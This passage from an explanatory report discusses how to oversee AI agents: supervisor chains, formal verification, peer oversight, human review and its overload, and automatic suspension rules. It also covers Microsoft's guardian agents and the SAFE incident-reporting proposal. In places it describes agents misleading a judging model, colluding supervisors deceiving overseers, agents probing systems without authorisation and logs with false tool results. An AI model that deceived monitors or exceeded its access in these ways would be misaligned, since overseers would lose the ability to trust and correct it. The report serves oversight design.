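These premises cannot all be true if even one agent can do serious harm. The first requires a supervisor for that agent, and the second implies that the supervisor can also do serious harm, so the first requires another supervisor above it. The third prevents this chain from looping back, so it never ends, which contradicts the fourth. Constraints such as caps weaken the second premise by reducing the harm a supervisor can do by acting, but they don't remove it, because a supervisor can still do harm by failing to act.

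**A core small enough to verify** would be an exception to the first premise. If engineers could prove in advance that the core always follows its rules, nobody would have to watch it while it ran. *FormalJudge* (2026) describes a related approach to judging agents. A language model extracts facts from a record of an agent's actions, and a logic program checks those facts against formal rules. Across three benchmarks, this scored 16.6% better on average than a language model judge. An agent's arguments cannot change how the logic program applies the rules, but the agent may still mislead the model that extracts the facts. If that model wrongly records that an engineer approved a change, the logic program will apply the rules correctly and still find that the change was allowed.

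Metere's work on Enclawed shows that a system can have many defects that its proofs don't cover. To check that the computer search of Enclawed's voting model could detect a fault, Metere weakened the model in two ways, and the search found a violation each time. But running the full system with real agents and hardware exposed 18 further defects. In one, an order to pause reached an agent but not the simulation it had started. Verification can remove the need to watch the part it covers, but somebody still has to test everything around that part and decide whether the rules are the right ones.

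**Mutual checking** drops the third premise by letting supervisors watch each other. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) calls an arrangement "k-oversight" if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and protection against k colluding agents requires (k+1)-oversight. In the paper's example, a single agent decides which lake each of a company's six factories uses. The company replaces it with three agents that each decide for two factories, so no agent is solely responsible if the fish die.

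If supervisors can suspend each other, a captured one could suspend the honest one first. It is safer to let each raise an alarm about the other and leave suspension to a third party. Mutual checking also fails if the supervisors collude, or if they share a flaw, as some of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The best evidence for mutual checking is Dai and colleagues' comparison of records, but it tests only whether two records agree, not whether either supervisor made the right decision.

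**Human authority** puts a person at the end of the chain. The Coalition's 2025 principles call meaningful human governance the ultimate objective, but warn that people who must intervene too often suffer "control fatigue" and stop checking properly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that more agents produce more actions and messages to follow. People can also do serious harm, so the first premise applies to them too. Companies accept a person at the end of the chain because that person has the right to decide and must answer for the result, though neither guarantees a correct decision.

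A person who reads only the supervisor's own log would also struggle to tell whether the supervisor is deceiving them. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to look for alterations in agents' records, with three people reading each record. By majority vote, they identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones. The person overseeing the supervisor therefore needs a second record that the supervisor did not write, and a way to revoke the supervisor's credentials that doesn't depend on the supervisor.

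## Which decisions stay with people

A person with final authority over a supervisor still has to decide how much to delegate to it. That person could approve every suspension, watch the supervisor work and step in when necessary, or write rules for it and review the results later.

### Forms of human involvement

Engineers say a human is "in the loop" when a system can't act until a person approves. The engineer in the 2 a.m. incident has this role, because the fix goes live only after the engineer approves it. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. People can also set rules in advance and review the records afterwards, as when a bank's software freezes a suspicious card at night and staff check the freeze in the morning.

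Requiring human approval is a cautious rule for agents but can be a dangerous one for their supervisor, because it delays the action until a person responds. The delay is safe when an agent wants to send a payment, since the money stays put. But if the supervisor needs approval to suspend that agent, the agent keeps running in the meantime.

Alerts can wait a long time for human review. If 300 alerts arrive in an hour and one reviewer spends two minutes on each, the reviewer clears 30 in that hour. The remaining 270 take another nine hours, so the last alert waits about that long. Ten reviewers could keep up only if none took a break.

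| Arrangement | When harm arrives in seconds | When alerts arrive by the hundred |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each agent's action | Works, because the action waits | Healthy work waits too, or reviewers approve without reading |
| A person approves each suspension | Too late | Suspect agents keep running while requests queue |
| A person watches and can intervene | Too late, unless someone can undo the harm | The person can follow only a fraction of the activity |
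| People set rules and review afterwards | Works if a rule covers the case | Works, and reviewers can check a sample |

The incidents described earlier fit this pattern. People intervened too late in the Cincinnati laboratory, after twelve minutes, and at OpenAI on 19 July, after more than five hours. Airlock's prewritten rules, by contrast, typically contained a fault in under a second.

### The case for letting the supervisor act alone

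Some attacks leave little time to get a person's approval. Microsoft (2026) describes a phishing campaign from a year earlier that took about fourteen days, and comparable recent activity that took 85 minutes and grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000. Two campaigns don't establish a trend, and 85 minutes is long enough for an attentive engineer to approve a suspension. But a single reviewer will need more than six hours to reach the alert if it is two hundredth in the queue.

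Adding a human check also achieves less than it seems to when the human is overloaded. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "oversight failure" for a breakdown in monitoring, checking or intervention that lets harm through although someone is nominally responsible for catching it. One kind is saturation, in which agents act faster than people can review. It wears down scrutiny in several ways:

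- Automation bias leads reviewers to trust automated output too much and stop forming their own view of the task.
- Repeated requests cause decision fatigue, until approval becomes a reflex.
- Reviewers may then disengage altogether.
- Over time, they can lose the skills and knowledge they would need to judge the work.

Automation bias may lead operators to assume that all is well because the supervisor has raised no alert, or to confirm a mistaken suspension because the supervisor recommended it. The Gradient Institute warns that saturation can set in long before any visible failure.

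The other kind of oversight failure is illegibility, where each log may be readable but the reasons for a decision are scattered across many agents' contexts and messages. If a recommendation to suspend an agent rests on forty messages in six logs, a reviewer with two minutes can check only the supervisor's summary, so requiring approval adds a delay without an independent check. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) describes human approval as a common security measure that isn't always advisable, with companies about to deploy agents by the thousand.

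Defenders of human approval can reply that tired reviewers need fewer requests, not a supervisor that bypasses them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the company slows the system, pauses low-priority agents or adds reviewers. The paper also recommends software that searches, groups and summarises agents' records, which would help make them easier to understand.

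This is a good answer for ordinary work, because a company can choose to run its agents more slowly. It is weaker for containment, because the company can't slow down an attacker, who may create hundreds of alerts to hide the one that matters.

### The case against

The most obvious danger is that the supervisor suspends healthy agents. In the earlier estimate, more than half of automatic suspensions would hit healthy agents even after a second check. A legitimate agent can behave anomalously, as the on-call agent does during an outage. Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents* rates the effect on users as low because the policy blocks only agents that behave anomalously and leaves legitimate agents alone, but this reasoning treats the two groups as separate.

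Pausing an agent briefly without human approval is justified because a mistaken pause of ten minutes usually does little harm, while a compromised agent can do permanent damage in that time. This reasoning doesn't justify automatically deleting an agent or shutting down a hospital's alarms.

A second objection is that responsibility may be unclear. If the supervisor wrongly stops an agent and a customer loses money, the software cannot be disciplined, and the blame could fall on the engineer who chose the threshold, the vendor that built the detector or the manager who approved its use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning accountability to particular roles in advance, since an investigation may never find a single decisive mistake. One named person could be accountable for the suspension rule and every suspension made under it.

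That seems fairer than blaming a reviewer who had two minutes to approve a decision and no real way to check it. But the owner of a rule can't foresee every situation, so someone who knows the circumstances still has to make the most serious decisions, such as whether a hospital can manage for an hour without a particular service.

Automatic action may also make people less attentive. If the supervisor handles every routine case, its operators get no practice, and the first case they have to judge themselves may be unusually hard. The Gradient Institute suggests reserving some decisions for people so that they keep up their skills. It also proposes testing reviewers by inserting known errors among their normal requests.

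If reviewers catch 36 of 40 planted errors when they have plenty of time but only 22 under their normal workload, the workload accounts for the 14 additional misses. The 4 errors they miss in both conditions call for better tools or training, since more time wouldn't help. The test can also show whether a reviewer who never overrules the supervisor has an excellent supervisor or has stopped reading, which ordinary statistics can't. However, it measures only the kinds of error its designers thought to plant.

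### Dividing the decisions

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that automated policy handle agents' low-risk, reversible actions, and that people review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, or about which the system has low confidence. The same division can apply to the supervisor's own actions, except when confidence is low. Low confidence is a reason to hold an agent's payment until a person reviews it, but a supervisor that is unsure about an agent shouldn't just leave it running. It should choose a milder response, such as holding one action.

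The supervisor should act alone when a person would probably be too late, the action affects little beyond its target, and someone can reverse it before it does serious harm. People should decide on actions that are broad or permanent. When an emergency calls for action that is both fast and broad, the supervisor can impose a short, limited hold while people decide on the rest.

**Pausing one agent** usually passes the test because it takes effect at once, stops only that agent and can expire after ten minutes unless a person extends it. It fails if the agent is halfway through a series of trades or is the only one passing on patients' alarms, so the operator should list such agents in advance and choose another response for them.

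**Revoking a shared credential** is a harder decision because it affects everyone who uses the account. Suppose twelve agents and a nightly backup all use one account, and the account starts downloading customer records. The log shows the account but not the agent responsible. Revoking the key would stop all thirteen users, and restoring them would require installing a new key in thirteen places. The supervisor should block downloads of customer records through that account and call a person, who decides whether to revoke the key. The block would also stop a thief who has copied the key from downloading those records, although the thief could still use the account for anything else it permits.

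The company can make this decision easier by giving each agent its own identity in advance. Revoking a credential then affects only one agent, and the supervisor can usually do it alone. The Gradient Institute advises against letting agents share credentials or use those of the people they work for. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced controls meant to restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee's own access.

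**Halting a whole service** should be a human decision, and an earlier section proposed requiring approval from two people. If the service sends payments, the supervisor could hold outgoing payments for five minutes while they decide. Holding every payment is a broad action, but the payments can go out once the hold ends. The operator has to set the time limit in advance because the harm grows as the hold continues.

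Even a prompt decision to halt agents doesn't stop them all immediately. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)* describes an emergency policy that an administrator switches on to block all agents. The policy blocks new access tokens at once, but existing sessions can last another 30 to 60 seconds. In that time, 1,000 agents each making one call a second could make up to 60,000 more calls. The halt also has to reach any agents that those agents launched, or they may keep running.

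The number of agents stopped is a poor measure of how broad a halt is. Stopping the hundreds of agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluation would have delayed research without interrupting service for any customer. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts suits that situation, but the same default could be dangerous in a hospital.

### Microsoft's guardian agents

Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, announced tools for containing risky agents on 19 October. Microsoft plans to keep a risk score for each agent and reduce what the agent may do as its score rises. According to Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026), the available responses include:

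- removing an agent's power to change data while letting it read
- limiting the data and network routes it can use
- ending temporary permissions early
- making higher-impact actions wait for a person's approval.

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents*, adds that the tools can shut an agent down.

"Guardian agents" are the part of the plan most like the Coalition's supervisor. They would investigate changes in risk and contain other agents. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Extends Security Oversight to Workplace AI Agents* (2026) reports Abdo as saying that people would set the policies and approval boundaries for this supervision. Each customer would therefore decide which steps a guardian agent may take without human approval.

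In October, Microsoft gave no release date for guardian agents. At its Ignite conference in November, it moved the agent risk scores to preview, a trial stage before full release, and made Perception, the platform to which guardian agents belong, generally available. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists the released agents as four "blue team" agents, which defend against attacks, and one called the Recon Agent, so customers may not be able to use guardian agents yet.

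A customer deciding whether to let a guardian agent suspend other agents would need to know how often it stops healthy agents, how many attacks it misses and how much harm occurs before it acts. Microsoft's figures from November don't show how well guardian agents would do on any of these. Microsoft reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in its management system, which measures adoption, and that Perception's Triage Agent can handle about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue, which measures coverage, not accuracy.

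### Official guidance and incident reports

Guidance from governments is less specific than Microsoft's controls. The Australian government funded *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, but the paper's recommendations don't commit the government to any policy. The paper leaves each company to decide how many requests a reviewer can handle. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 countries, which found that agents' failures pose distinctive risks because people have fewer chances to intervene. It also notes that AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, requires companies to log the full chain of agents' actions. Reviewers need that log whether they decide before or after an agent acts.

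People also have to decide whether to deploy an agent. Conventional risk assessment requires a list of everything a system will do, which nobody can write for an agent with a broad job. The Gradient Institute suggests such agents could submit their plans for approval, or earn wider use gradually, as an apprentice does. Approving a plan takes less time than approving every step in it, but plan approval would be of limited use for an on-call agent, which discovers what to do as it works.

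Assessors also have little evidence from past failures, because public databases mostly record incidents that have already become news. A proposal from August 2026 would collect more. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, drafted a reporting scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Members would report an AI system that:

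- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report some near misses. Members would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Companies would have to report regardless of intent, even if an agent had mistaken a real system for a simulation.

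These deadlines help companies learn from an incident, but they are far too long for containing one. They also would have made little difference to OpenAI's first public notice in July, which came a day after the company linked its agents to the attack. An earlier report might have been more useful, since OpenAI staff had noticed in late May that isolated agents could reach the internet. Whether that would count as a near miss under SAFE depends on its final wording.

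The draft offers no legal protection to companies that disclose damaging details, and the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information. The three main categories also leave out cases where a supervisor wrongly stops a healthy agent. If SAFE collected only attacks that got through, its members would learn much more about the harm from acting too late than about the harm from acting too readily.

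Investigators would need a second, independent record in addition to the logs from the software that runs an agent. Dai and colleagues found omissions in such logs, and transcripts from the July incident contained false tool results. Axios quotes Justin Boitano of Nvidia comparing that software to an aircraft's flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does, but these flaws make the comparison too generous.
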